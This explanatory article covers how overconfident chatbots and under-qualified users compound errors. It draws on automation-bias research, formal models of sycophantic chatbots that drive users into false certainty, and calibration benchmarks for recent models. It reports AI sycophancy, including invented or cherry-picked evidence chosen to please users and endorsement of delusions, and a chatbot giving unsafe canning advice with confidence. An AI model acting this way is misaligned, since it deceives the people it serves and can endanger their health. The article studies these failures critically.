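# When an overconfident AI system and an under-qualified user make each other's errors worse

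## What a joint failure of person and AI system is

AI assistants such as ChatGPT answer questions on almost any subject, and many users know little about the subject they ask about. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that produces text by following patterns in a very large body of earlier text. Some answers are wrong, and some users act on them. A *joint failure* is a wrong decision that would not have happened without both a wrong or misleading output and a user who did not correct it.

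Suppose a tax accountant asks a chatbot how long to boil jars of green beans so that they keep through the winter. The chatbot answers 45 minutes at a rolling boil and lists the steps, without expressing any doubt. The answer is wrong and dangerous because boiling water does not get hot enough to kill the spores that cause botulism, and green beans, unlike most fruit, are not acidic enough to stop the spores from growing. They need a pressure canner. Anyone who had taken a course in food preservation would have noticed the error, but the accountant does not and fills twenty jars. The beans look and smell fine, though they are not safe to eat.

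The accountant is an *under-qualified user*, a person who lacks the knowledge to check a particular answer, whatever their expertise elsewhere. The same person would probably have caught a wrong answer about depreciation. The AI system's part in the failure is *overconfidence*, stated or conveyed confidence that exceeds accuracy, which people show too. A single answer can't establish overconfidence, because *calibration*, the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, can only be measured over many answers. For example, a model that gives 90% confidence on a hundred answers and gets ninety right is well calibrated. Either party could also have chosen *abstention*, or declining to answer. The chatbot could have withheld a boiling time, and the accountant could have left the question open and put the beans in the freezer.

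Following the recipe was *overreliance*, which means accepting AI output that is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider definition that also covers handing over a decision the user should have kept, as does *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Acceptance of wrong output is easier to count. Ibrahim and colleagues also stress that overreliance is a behavior rather than a feeling. A user who distrusts chatbots but follows one anyway, because it is late and the beans are going soft, overrelies as much as an enthusiast does. The opposite mistake is *underreliance*, rejecting or ignoring AI output that is right.

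### How many errors get through

A wrong answer does harm of this kind only if the user accepts it. So the rate of uncaught errors is a product:

uncaught errors = model's error rate × user's acceptance rate for wrong answers

The *detection rate* is the share of the system's errors that a given user notices and does not act on, or one minus the acceptance rate. If a model gets 10% of its answers wrong, a user who catches 80% of the errors is left with uncaught errors in 2% of answers (0.10 × 0.20), while a user who catches 10% is left with them in 9% (0.10 × 0.90). The second user ends up with four and a half times as many uncaught errors from the same model. To bring the second user down to 2% by improving the model alone, its developers would have to cut its error rate to about 2.2%.

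The product is one half of a fuller equation. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked it out for breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray film and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. They split the reader's failures by whether the machine had failed:

P(wrong decision) = P(machine wrong) × P(person wrong, given machine wrong) + P(machine right) × P(person wrong, given machine right)

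The first product is the rate of uncaught errors, and the second is the rate of errors from underreliance, when the user rejects a right answer. The second can be larger. Suppose the careful user above, who catches 80% of errors, also rejects 5% of the right answers and goes wrong each time. That adds 4.5 percentage points (0.90 × 0.05) to the 2% of uncaught errors.

The acceptance rate in the formula has to come from the wrong answers that users actually meet, because errors tend to cluster on the hard cases. Strigini and colleagues spend much of their paper on this point. In their illustrative figures, which they say are realistic in order of magnitude but describe no particular product, the software misses 7% of easy cancers and 41% of difficult ones. When the software misses a cancer, the human reader also misses it in 18% of easy cases and 90% of difficult ones. With four easy cancers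 to every difficult one, the uncaught-error rate is 8.4% when each class is calculated separately. Multiplying the software's average error rate (13.8%) by the average of the reader's failure rates (32.4%) gives 4.5%, which leaves out nearly half of the uncaught errors.

### Amplification and coincidence

Errors by a person and an AI system can cluster on the same cases even if neither influences the other. A faint tumour, for example, may be hard for both pattern-matching software and the human eye to detect. *Amplification* is a stronger claim, that one party's error makes the other's more likely or more firmly held. Without that influence, two errors on the same case are not amplification, however bad the result.

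An example with invented numbers shows why the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a model answers 10% of well-posed questions about preserving food incorrectly, and users accept 60% of its wrong answers when its tone is neutral. A misconceived question ("how long should I boil...") raises the error rate to 25%, and a confident tone raises the acceptance rate to 90%.

| | Users accept 60% of wrong answers | Users accept 90% of wrong answers |
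|---|---|---|
| Model wrong 10% of the time | 6% uncaught | 9% uncaught |
| Model wrong 25% of the time | 15% uncaught | 22.5% uncaught |

The worse question alone adds 9 percentage points to the starting 6%, and the more confident tone alone adds 3. Together they add 16.5, which is 4.5 more than the sum. That surplus comes from multiplying the two rates, so it doesn't show that the two errors make each other worse. The total would also be 22.5% if the model were wrong about canned vegetables a quarter of the time however anyone phrased the question, and the accountant accepted nine in ten wrong statements about canning whatever their tone.

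So the empirical question is whether each party really shifts the other's rate. It matters for the remedy, since a better-phrased question or a more hesitant answer would do nothing for the accountant if the errors merely coincide. Records of past decisions seldom settle it. Strigini and colleagues point out that a reader may fail far more often when the software fails only because the sample mixes easy and difficult films, while within each group the software's output makes no difference to the reader. An experimenter can do better by holding the subject matter fixed and changing one party's contribution at a time. Three links need that kind of test:

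- From model confidence to user acceptance. Do people accept the same wrong answer more often when it comes in a surer tone? Ibrahim and colleagues list features that could have this effect, among them citations, orderly structure and assertive phrasing, and they note that fabricated content often arrives in the same fluent language as fact.
- From user input to model error. Does a question with a false premise, or one that leaves out something essential, make a wrong answer more likely? *Sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with what the user has said, whether or not it is true, is one way this could happen. Omission is another, and needs no agreement at all: a model cannot allow for a kidney disease that the user never mentioned.
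- From repetition to growing certainty. As a conversation goes on, the user may restate the mistaken belief with the chatbot's answer now behind it, and the earlier wrong answer becomes part of the text from which the model produces its next one. Does either grow surer as a result?

With only the links from confidence to acceptance and from input to error, the chance of joint failure within a single exchange rises from 6% to 22.5%. Repeated exchanges could keep raising both the acceptance rate and the error rate. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which sycophantic answers reinforce users' existing beliefs and discourage them from evaluating those beliefs critically, but their position paper draws on other people's studies and does not measure the loop itself.

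### Where the idea comes from

This worry predates chatbots. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about industrial plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation can worsen the problem of human error that it is supposed to remove. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, which mostly means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Vigilance studies had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a written log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over is also hard, because skills fade without use and a failure calls for more skill than usual.

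Bainbridge's sharpest point is that a plant installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, then asks the operator to judge whether those decisions are right. She called this "an impossible task". She also observed that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Operators get less practice as systems improve, so the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. The paper draws on plant experience and other people's studies, and has no experiment of its own. It also assumes an operator who once had the skill, or whose employer could teach it, whereas the accountant with the beans never had it. Bainbridge did worry about what would happen when the former manual operators retired, since the automated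 plants of her day relied on their skills.

Experimental psychologists later named one part of this *automation bias*, the tendency to favour an automated suggestion over other evidence, even when that evidence is right. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on work with Kathleen Mosier, divides the resulting mistakes into two types. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong directive without checking it against other information, or despite that information.

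In one experiment, 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights in which they tracked a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges and reported their position at points on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They were told beforehand that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false directives on six others. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. This is fairly direct evidence of amplification in one direction, from aid to user, because the aid's failures made people miss events they would otherwise have seen. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false directives, despite having accurate instruments in front of them, and almost a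 quarter followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so removing it would have caused more errors than it prevented. They also underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82% when it was 94%. People can evidently overrely on a device that they underrate, which supports treating reliance as behaviour. Alberdi (2009) objects to the term "over-reliance" on related grounds. The term suggests a single cause when there may be several, and it encourages organisations to retrain people even though training does not address all of those causes.

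Research on advice-taking grew up separately, and at first sight it found the opposite. In the standard experiment, which dates from the 1990s, a "judge" makes an estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is the distance the judge moved divided by the distance to the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

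A person who guesses that two cities are 100 km apart, hears 200 and settles on 130 has given the advice a weight of 0.3, which is roughly typical. If both estimates are equally good, it is best to average them, a weight of 0.5, so people typically underuse advice. This conflicts with automation bias less than it seems to, because these people had already committed to their own estimate, and on difficult questions people tend to rely on advice too much. An under-qualified user faces a difficult question and often has no first estimate to defend.

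The same research found early on that confident advisers are more persuasive. Sah (2013) cautions that in many of those studies the more confident advisers were also more accurate, so it was reasonable to follow them. Following a confident chatbot is reasonable only to the extent that the model is well calibrated.

### What a public chatbot changes

Skitka's students had instructions, two practice sessions with feedback, a short list of events to watch for and gauges they knew were accurate, yet they still obeyed about two-thirds of the false directives. A member of the public who opens a chatbot has no training and no defined task. People can ask the same chatbot about beans, leases and chest pain, and Ibrahim and colleagues warn that this breadth can create an illusion of universal competence, which hides how unevenly the system performs across fields. Unlike a gauge reading in the red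 zone, a chatbot's answer can also be partly right, which makes its failures far from obvious.

The accountant also has no second source in the conversation. They could look up a canning guide or call someone who knows, but nothing on the screen contradicts the 45 minutes, and it takes some knowledge of canning to suspect that the figure is worth checking. Asking the same chatbot whether it is sure does not provide an independent check.

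The other change is that the machine's errors depend much more on the user's input than they did in a cockpit. In the flight simulation, the experimenters had fixed the false directives in advance, so nothing the students believed could make the aid worse. Screening software processes the same film whatever the reader expects to find. Pilots could always enter a wrong setting, but a chatbot's user supplies the whole question, with their own beliefs about the subject built into it. This can also help the user, because a chatbot asked about boiling times can reply that boiling will not work, whereas a gauge cannot correct a pilot's misconception.

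## Formal models of how the two errors feed each other

Several papers published in 2026 mathematically model the loop between a user's beliefs and a chatbot's answers. Such models can show whether the loop alone is enough to produce false certainty, and how much of that certainty disappears when one link is removed. They can't show that real conversations work this way, because the loop is one of their assumptions.

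Much of this work starts from *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), which set out to explain reports of people who left long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. The paper models the user as a perfect reasoner to rule out careless thinking as the cause.

### One round of conversation

The model has a single question with two possible answers. For the accountant with the green beans, either boiling makes the jars safe or it doesn't. The conversation runs in rounds of four steps:

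1. The user voices an opinion, picked at random in proportion to their belief. Someone who thinks it 60% likely that boiling is safe says so in 60% of rounds.
2. The bot privately draws two facts that bear on the question, such as a grandmother who boiled her beans for forty years without harm, or a family that fell ill. Each fact favours the right answer with probability 3/5 and the wrong one with probability 2/5.
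3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π it does so sycophantically, choosing the report that most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, whether or not the report is true. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates their belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Bayes' rule is easiest to follow in odds:

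new odds on the falsehood = old odds × (chance of this report if the falsehood were true ÷ chance of this report if it were not)

A naive user assumes that the bot is impartial, so a report favouring the falsehood multiplies the user's odds by (3/5) ÷ (2/5), or 1.5, and a report favouring the truth divides them by 1.5.

Chandra and colleagues started every user at even odds and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They measured the share of users who at any point became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They chose these numbers arbitrarily but report that the pattern of results does not depend strongly on them.

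### A conversation worked by hand

Suppose the accountant starts at even odds, happens to say that boiling is probably enough, and is talking to a bot that always flatters (π = 1). The bot sends back a report in favour of boiling, and the odds rise to 1.5 to 1, or 60%. The accountant is now more likely to repeat the opinion. If they keep repeating it, a second report raises their confidence to 69% and a third to 77%. After eleven such reports the odds are about 86 to 1, just short of 99%, and the twelfth raises them to 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Each report favouring the truth cancels one favouring the falsehood, so the accountant passes the 99% threshold once reports for the falsehood outnumber reports for the truth by twelve.

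This is amplification in the strict sense, because each misleading report makes the accountant more likely to voice the opinion that leads to another. The chance of a misleading report rises from 50% at the start to 60% after one, 77% after three and 92% after six.

Solving the model exactly shows that, with a bot like this, about 74% of users whose first stated opinion is wrong end up certain of it. Chandra and colleagues write that the first opinion a user expresses decides which way they go, which is slightly too strong, because a user who is 60% confident in the wrong opinion still voices the true one in two rounds out of five.

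### Bots that invent and bots that select

The simulations compared several kinds of bot. The model is simple enough to solve exactly at the extremes, and the table gives the results for a naive user who starts at even odds.

| Bot | Report favours the falsehood after the user voices the falsehood | Report favours the falsehood after the user voices the truth | Users who reach 99% certainty in the falsehood |
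|---|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% | under 1% |
| Invents reports at random | 50% | 50% | about 23% |
| Reports only true facts, chosen to please | 64% | 16% | about 15% |
| Invents whatever pleases | 100% | 0% | 50% |

Chandra and colleagues included the random inventor as a control, because its errors have nothing to do with what the user believes. Averaged over all users, the random and flattering inventors both favour the falsehood in half of their reports, but the flatterer produces more than twice as many falsely certain users. The gap arises because the flatterer's misleading reports follow the user's opinion, which is the only difference between the two bots. In the simulations, the flatterer did more damage than the random inventor at every level of π above zero, and more than the impartial bot even at π = 0.1. At π = 0.5, the bottom of the 50–70% range that the paper takes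 from measurements of real models, the exact solution is that roughly 30% of the flatterer's users become falsely certain.

The bot that reports only true facts is harder to dismiss as a contrivance, because it resembles a chatbot that cites real sources but has learned to please. With two facts to choose from, it can find one that supports the falsehood 64% of the time (1 − 0.6 × 0.6). Its reports still favour the truth on balance if the user is less than about 71% sure of the falsehood. Above that level, the bot's selection outweighs the evidence, and three reports in a row supporting the falsehood are enough to take a user there from even odds. A user who detected and ignored 100% of invented claims would be in much the same position as someone talking to this bot. Checking claims one at a time helps a good deal, but it doesn't reveal what the chatbot left out.

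### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then modeled a warned user, who knows exactly how the bot chooses its reports but not how often it flatters (π). This user starts out thinking every value of π is equally likely and revises that belief along with their belief about the question. If the replies keep matching whatever the user has just said, the user infers a high π, discounts the reports and stays near 50% confidence on the question.

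Warnings sharply reduced the rate of false certainty at every level of sycophancy, but not to the rate seen with the impartial bot. With a bot that could invent reports, the excess was significant from π = 0.1 to π = 0.5 and shrank from 0.6 upwards, because heavy flattery is easier to detect. Warned users did worse when the bot could report only true facts. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selected truths are harder to detect statistically than invented reports.

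The remaining danger to the warned user is small in absolute terms. It is limited by Ville's inequality, a general theorem of probability. If people start at even odds and understand their source correctly apart from something they know they are unsure about, as the warned user does, at most 1 in 99 of them will ever reach 99% certainty in a falsehood, averaged over the possibilities they allowed for. A naive user facing a constant flatterer has a 50% chance of doing so. Most of the false certainty in this model therefore comes from users, the "ideal Bayesians" of the title, who reason perfectly from a mistaken picture of the bot. Chandra and colleagues fairly answer that even a very slight increase matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

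They compare the warned user's position to "Bayesian persuasion", a result in economics in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor selects evidence. *Sweet Little Lies* (2026) applies this idea to emotional-support chatbots. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of needing support and engages only if they think the chance is at least 50%. Without the chatbot's reports, they never engage. The chatbot can report trouble every time there is trouble, and also in 43% of the cases where there is none. Its reports of trouble are then right half the time, which is just enough to persuade the user, so the user engages 60% of the time. The user's expected payoff does not fall. But that average can hide the occasional user who ends up badly wrong, and the simulations count those users.

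### Certainty without progress

Batista and Griffiths (2026) studied a milder kind of flattery in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. Their chatbot produces typical examples of whatever the user has proposed, as though the proposal were true, rather than looking for the most pleasing report.

In their derivation, a user has seen some initial evidence d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h|d₀). The user picks one hypothesis, h\*, in proportion to those probabilities and shares it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h\* and draw examples from the real world, and over many rounds the user would settle on whichever hypothesis best predicts real data. The sycophantic chatbot instead draws an example d from p(d|h\*), the distribution that would hold if h\* were true. The user takes it for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule. Averaged over all the hypotheses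 the user might have shared and all the examples that might have come back, the new belief in h is:

Σ over d of [p(d|h) p(h|d₀) ÷ Σ over h′ of p(d|h′) p(h′|d₀)] × [Σ over h\* of p(d|h\*) p(h\*|d₀)]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule. The second is the chance that the chatbot sends example d, which is the chance of the user naming each hypothesis times the chance of that hypothesis yielding d, summed over all hypotheses. The denominator of the first bracket is the same sum in different letters, so the two cancel. This leaves p(h|d₀) times the sum of p(d|h) over all possible examples. That sum is 1, so the average belief after the exchange is p(h|d₀), the same as before.

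For example, suppose the accountant is 60% sure that boiling is safe, and a typical example favours whichever hypothesis is true three times in five. The chance that an example favours boiling is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. Such an example raises the accountant's belief to 69.2%, and the opposite kind lowers it to 50%. The expected belief after one example is therefore 0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50%, or 60%, the same as before.

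Yet each user grows more certain. Someone who keeps proposing that boiling is safe sees about three examples that support the idea for every two that count against it, and needs about 55 examples on average to go from 60% to 99% confidence. Batista and Griffiths argue this for a user who sticks to one hypothesis, but picking a hypothesis afresh each round gives the same result, because any sequence of examples is then as probable as it would be if the user had picked one hypothesis at the start and kept it. In a large group who all begin at 60%, about 60% end up nearly sure that boiling is safe and about 40% nearly sure that it isn't, so the group's average is still 60%.

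Both results hold because the examples arrive in exactly the proportions the user already expected. On average they give the user no reason to shift, and nothing looks suspicious, but in every particular run the examples come to favor one side. Whether the beans are actually safe has no effect at any stage. A user who knew where the examples came from would learn nothing from them and stay at 60%.

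A chatbot that picks the most pleasing report, as in the four-step model, does move the average belief. If a group starts out 60% sure of the falsehood, about 74% of its members end up certain of it. Strong flattery therefore pushes a population further toward what it already leaned toward. Batista and Griffiths tested their prediction of unearned confidence on 557 people.

### Where lack of knowledge enters

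Chandra and colleagues report that a stronger initial belief in the truth lowers the rate of false certainty in every condition. Part of the reason is distance. A user who begins 90% sure of the truth needs a net seventeen misleading reports to reach 99% certainty in the falsehood, against twelve from even odds. The larger part is that such a user seldom voices the falsehood, so the flattery mostly confirms the truth. For a naive user and a bot that always invents whatever pleases, the exact figures are:

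| Belief in the truth at the start | Users who become 99% sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|
| 40% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 26% |
| 77% | 3% |
| 90% | 0.02% |

The same bot does almost no harm to a user who knows the subject but serious harm to one with a mild misconception. Both users end up 99% confident on equally worthless evidence, so the bot doesn't inform the knowledgeable user either.

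An initial belief captures little of a user's expertise, because everyone in the model knows exactly how much each fact is worth and an under-qualified user doesn't. A food scientist would give the grandmother's forty years of luck very little weight, while the accountant might find them decisive. The model also leaves out the ability to recognise an invented study. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) treats a person's understanding of AI and the source of their prior beliefs as variables. It argues that informed and neutral users are both open to persuasion, because over repeated conversations they come to trust unsupported statements as if they were checkable. This argument describes a mechanism, so it can't show how much protection expertise gives.

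### Outside evidence, other people and the chatbot's memory

In the four-step model, the user never consults any source but the bot, and the bot's level of sycophancy is fixed. Later papers have mostly extended the model by relaxing restrictions like these.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, replaced the rounds with a continuous equation. They write H for the logarithm of the odds on the false belief, so that zero means even odds. For a user with no initial leaning it reads:

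dH/dt = aH − 2r sinh H

The term aH is the chatbot's feedback, which pushes a belief further in the direction it already leans. The other term is the user's tendency to drift back toward doubt, with strength r. It depends on sinh H, which grows slowly near zero and very fast further out. If a is less than 2r, any leaning dies away. Above that threshold, a small leaning grows until the two terms balance. With r = 0.5, the threshold is a = 1, and the belief settles at about 74% when a = 1.2 and about 90% when a = 2.

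The feedback a is the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user likes being flattered, so the loop stops if either is zero. Ghosh and colleagues represent an informed user by setting the liking for flattery close to zero. They therefore assume that informed users are immune, whereas a remaining risk for these users follows from the four-step model. They also chose their parameter values rather than estimating them from real conversations.

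Their equation includes outside evidence as a separate push toward the truth, and a strong enough push can dislodge a settled false belief. Outside evidence works less well against a chatbot that cherry-picks true facts, because the chatbot's evidence favors whichever side the user leans toward. The more weight the user gives to cited sources, the more this strengthens the feedback. Ghosh and colleagues suggest testing for this by starting several separate conversations, leaning slightly one way or the other in each, and checking whether the evidence changes sides. The user doesn't need to know the subject to do this.

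In a sequel, *Teacher Knows It Best*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) placed simulated users in a social network where each user is drawn toward their neighbours' views. Without intervention, the network stayed stuck in the false belief. A few well-connected "teachers" who moved steadily toward the truth eventually pulled the others out. For a fixed budget, a few fast-learning teachers did better than many slow ones, provided the teachers started out sufficiently mistaken. The equations guarantee that the teachers find the truth, so the result concerns how a correction spreads, not where it comes from.

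According to Ghosh and colleagues, the chatbot in a 2026 model by Gallacher becomes more sycophantic as the user becomes more satisfied, which speeds up the spiral. Something similar may happen during training. Developers commonly tune chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which favours answers that score well with a "reward model", a program trained to predict human preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of a set of slanted prompts, and found that the agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts.

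The most serious challenge to the four-step model comes from real conversations. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had gone through delusional episodes while using chatbots. The aim was to test the loop against a rival account, in which the chatbot merely echoes the user, whose beliefs would have developed in much the same way without it. In their model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later endorsements more likely, and this effect fades from turn to turn. Influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, and from each party's earlier messages to its own later ones.

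A version with all four paths fitted the logs much better than one without the path from chatbot to user. The user's messages had the largest immediate effect on the chatbot, but it halved in less than half a turn. The chatbot's effect on its own later messages took about two and a half turns to halve, and because the chatbots endorsed delusions so often, these effects accumulated. On average, the chatbot's earlier endorsements roughly tripled the odds of another one. Each of the other three paths multiplied the odds by 1.3 to 1.5.

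The bot in the four-step model has no memory. It responds only to the user's latest opinion, so a user who begins to doubt gets reports that support the doubt. If Mehta and colleagues are right, a real chatbot may keep affirming the false belief after the user has wavered, and the model omits the strongest path by which the two errors feed each other.

Their evidence does not prove that the influence is causal, as they acknowledge. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. The analysis shows that one kind of message tends to precede another, but a conversation that stayed on one delusional theme for an hour would produce that pattern even if neither party influenced the other. The difficult X-ray films in breast-cancer screening posed the same problem. The labels also record what is endorsed in a message, and a person can type something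 without believing it.

### One exchange

Most of this mathematics concerns long conversations that the user never ends, but the accountant asked one question and went to fill the jars. With a multiplier of 1.5, a single reply raises a user's confidence only from 50% to 60%, but the multiplier depends on how reliable the user thinks the source is. If the accountant believes that the chatbot is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, one answer multiplies the odds by 19 and raises their confidence from 50% to 95%. If they ask again, get the same answer and treat it as independent evidence, their confidence rises to 99.7%. A surer tone might well raise the multiplier, but the four-step model doesn't include tone, and its bot states true and invented facts in the same way.

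## Tests of how well models know when they are wrong

Researchers measure a model's calibration by asking it many questions, recording the probability it assigns to each answer, and comparing those probabilities with how often the answers are correct. No user takes part, so these tests measure only the model's contribution to a joint failure.

### How researchers measure calibration

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) ran an unusually hard test in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis (roughly, calculus on curved spaces) that it had, by its own estimate, at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability of success for each conjecture and then worked on them for about three weeks. The team dropped 13 problems that turned out to be already solved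 or badly stated. The model solved nine of the other 87, and the team checked the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify mathematics step by step.

The simplest measure of overconfidence is average confidence minus accuracy. The model's average stated probability of success was 0.617 and its success rate was 0.103, a difference of 0.514. Its stated probabilities implied that it would solve about 54 problems.

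An average can hide errors that cancel out. A model that is 20 points too sure of its hard answers and 20 points too unsure of its easy ones would appear perfect. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) avoids this by sorting the answers into bands of stated confidence and measuring the gap in each band:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average stated probability − share correct|

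| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 | 0.477 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 | 0.568 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 | 0.548 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 | 0.450 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 | 0.900 |

Weighting each band's gap by the band's share of the 87 problems gives an ECE of 0.513. This is almost equal to the overall gap because the model was overconfident in every band.

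Confidence scores can have a low ECE without being useful. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. If ChatGPT had given each conjecture a 10.3% chance, it would have been perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not have helped a mathematician decide which problem to try first.

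The *Brier score* grades each answer separately and averages the results. Each answer scores (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and one given with 60% scores 0.36. Forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. ChatGPT scored 0.351. Stating 50% for every problem would have scored 0.25, and always stating the true success rate, which nobody knew beforehand, would have scored about 0.09.

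The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking ability as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ChatGPT's AUROC was 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems that it had rated at 0.75 or above (23.5%) and five of the other 70 (7.1%). A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have done well to start with those, even though their stated probabilities were far too high.

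The evidence that the model can rank problems by its chance of solving them is weaker than the evidence that it is overconfident. With only nine successes, a standard approximation gives a range of about 0.52 to 0.91 for the AUROC, and five of the nine came from two groups of closely related problems. The model also chose the problems itself, so the test provides no evidence about probabilities below 50%. The ranking would have improved the forecasts only slightly. Replacing each stated probability with the success rate of its band, which is possible only in hindsight, lowers the Brier score to about 0.083, compared with 0.093 for forecasting the base rate every time.

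Still, a model can evidently rank its answers usefully while stating probabilities that are far too high. The ranking helps people who have several answers to compare. The accountant has only one answer, about one batch of beans, so a ranking is no use to them and the stated probability misleads them.

### Hard questions and easy ones

The gap between confidence and accuracy is much smaller on more ordinary questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions, including science trivia, reading comprehension and logic puzzles from a law-school entrance test. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on the logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right, but nearly all of them were underconfident on the science and reading questions.

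Logic puzzles differ from science trivia in more ways than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test, *LifeEval*, that varies only difficulty. The model receives a person's sex and an age they have reached. It guesses the age at which the person died and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US actuarial tables supply the true probability for any guess. In the hardest version, with a margin of one year, the models' stated probability averaged 34.2%, compared with a true figure of 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, the average was 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%.

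Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s as the *hard-easy effect*. Michael and colleagues favor the explanation that confidence responds to difficulty less than accuracy does, so it is too high when accuracy is low and too low when accuracy is high. This explanation doesn't require vanity or any other motive. It accounts for the shape of the results, but not for why confidence responds so weakly.

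The five "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, did well on LifeEval, averaging 53.5% confidence with a true probability of 54.2%. The other six averaged 66.5% confidence with a true probability of 52.8%. Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, averaged 79.8% confidence, which hardly changed with the difficulty of the question. Reasoning may not explain the whole difference between the groups, since the other six also included the smallest and oldest models.

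The hard-easy effect makes joint failures more likely even when the model and the user don't amplify each other's errors. A model's confidence is least trustworthy on the questions it most often gets wrong, no matter who is asking, and those are not always the questions that people find hard.

### Recent models and one human tester

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen models with one human volunteer on 200 multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote the questions themselves and kept them private so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter concerned physical situations, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. The rest covered exact arithmetic, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could work out, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular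 day. Each model answered every question three times, while the volunteer answered each one once, with internet access and a one-minute limit.

The last column below, calculated from the accuracy figures, shows the Brier score each model would have received if it had given its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score if always stating own accuracy |
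|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human tester | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 (standard effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.169 | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Two models beat the human tester on the Brier score, but only by 0.002, which is less than either model's variation between runs, and partly because they knew more answers. The tester had the lowest ECE, and the tester's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than any model's did, cutting the Brier score from 0.208 to 0.105. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the result shows that the best models of early 2026 could state probabilities about as sensibly as a careful person on questions like these.

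Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident in all four categories. On the unknowable questions, the stronger models usually gave their confidence as 25%, the chance of a blind guess being right among four options, but they were right more often than that. Underconfidence like this encourages users to rely on models too little.

Other models did far worse. Someone who guesses blindly and always states 25% confidence can expect a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models scored worse than that, although they answered between 55% and 69% of the questions correctly. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model but one of Google's newest in the test. A user cannot assume that a recent model will be well calibrated, or that two models from the same company will be equally well calibrated.

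### Asking a chatbot whether it is sure

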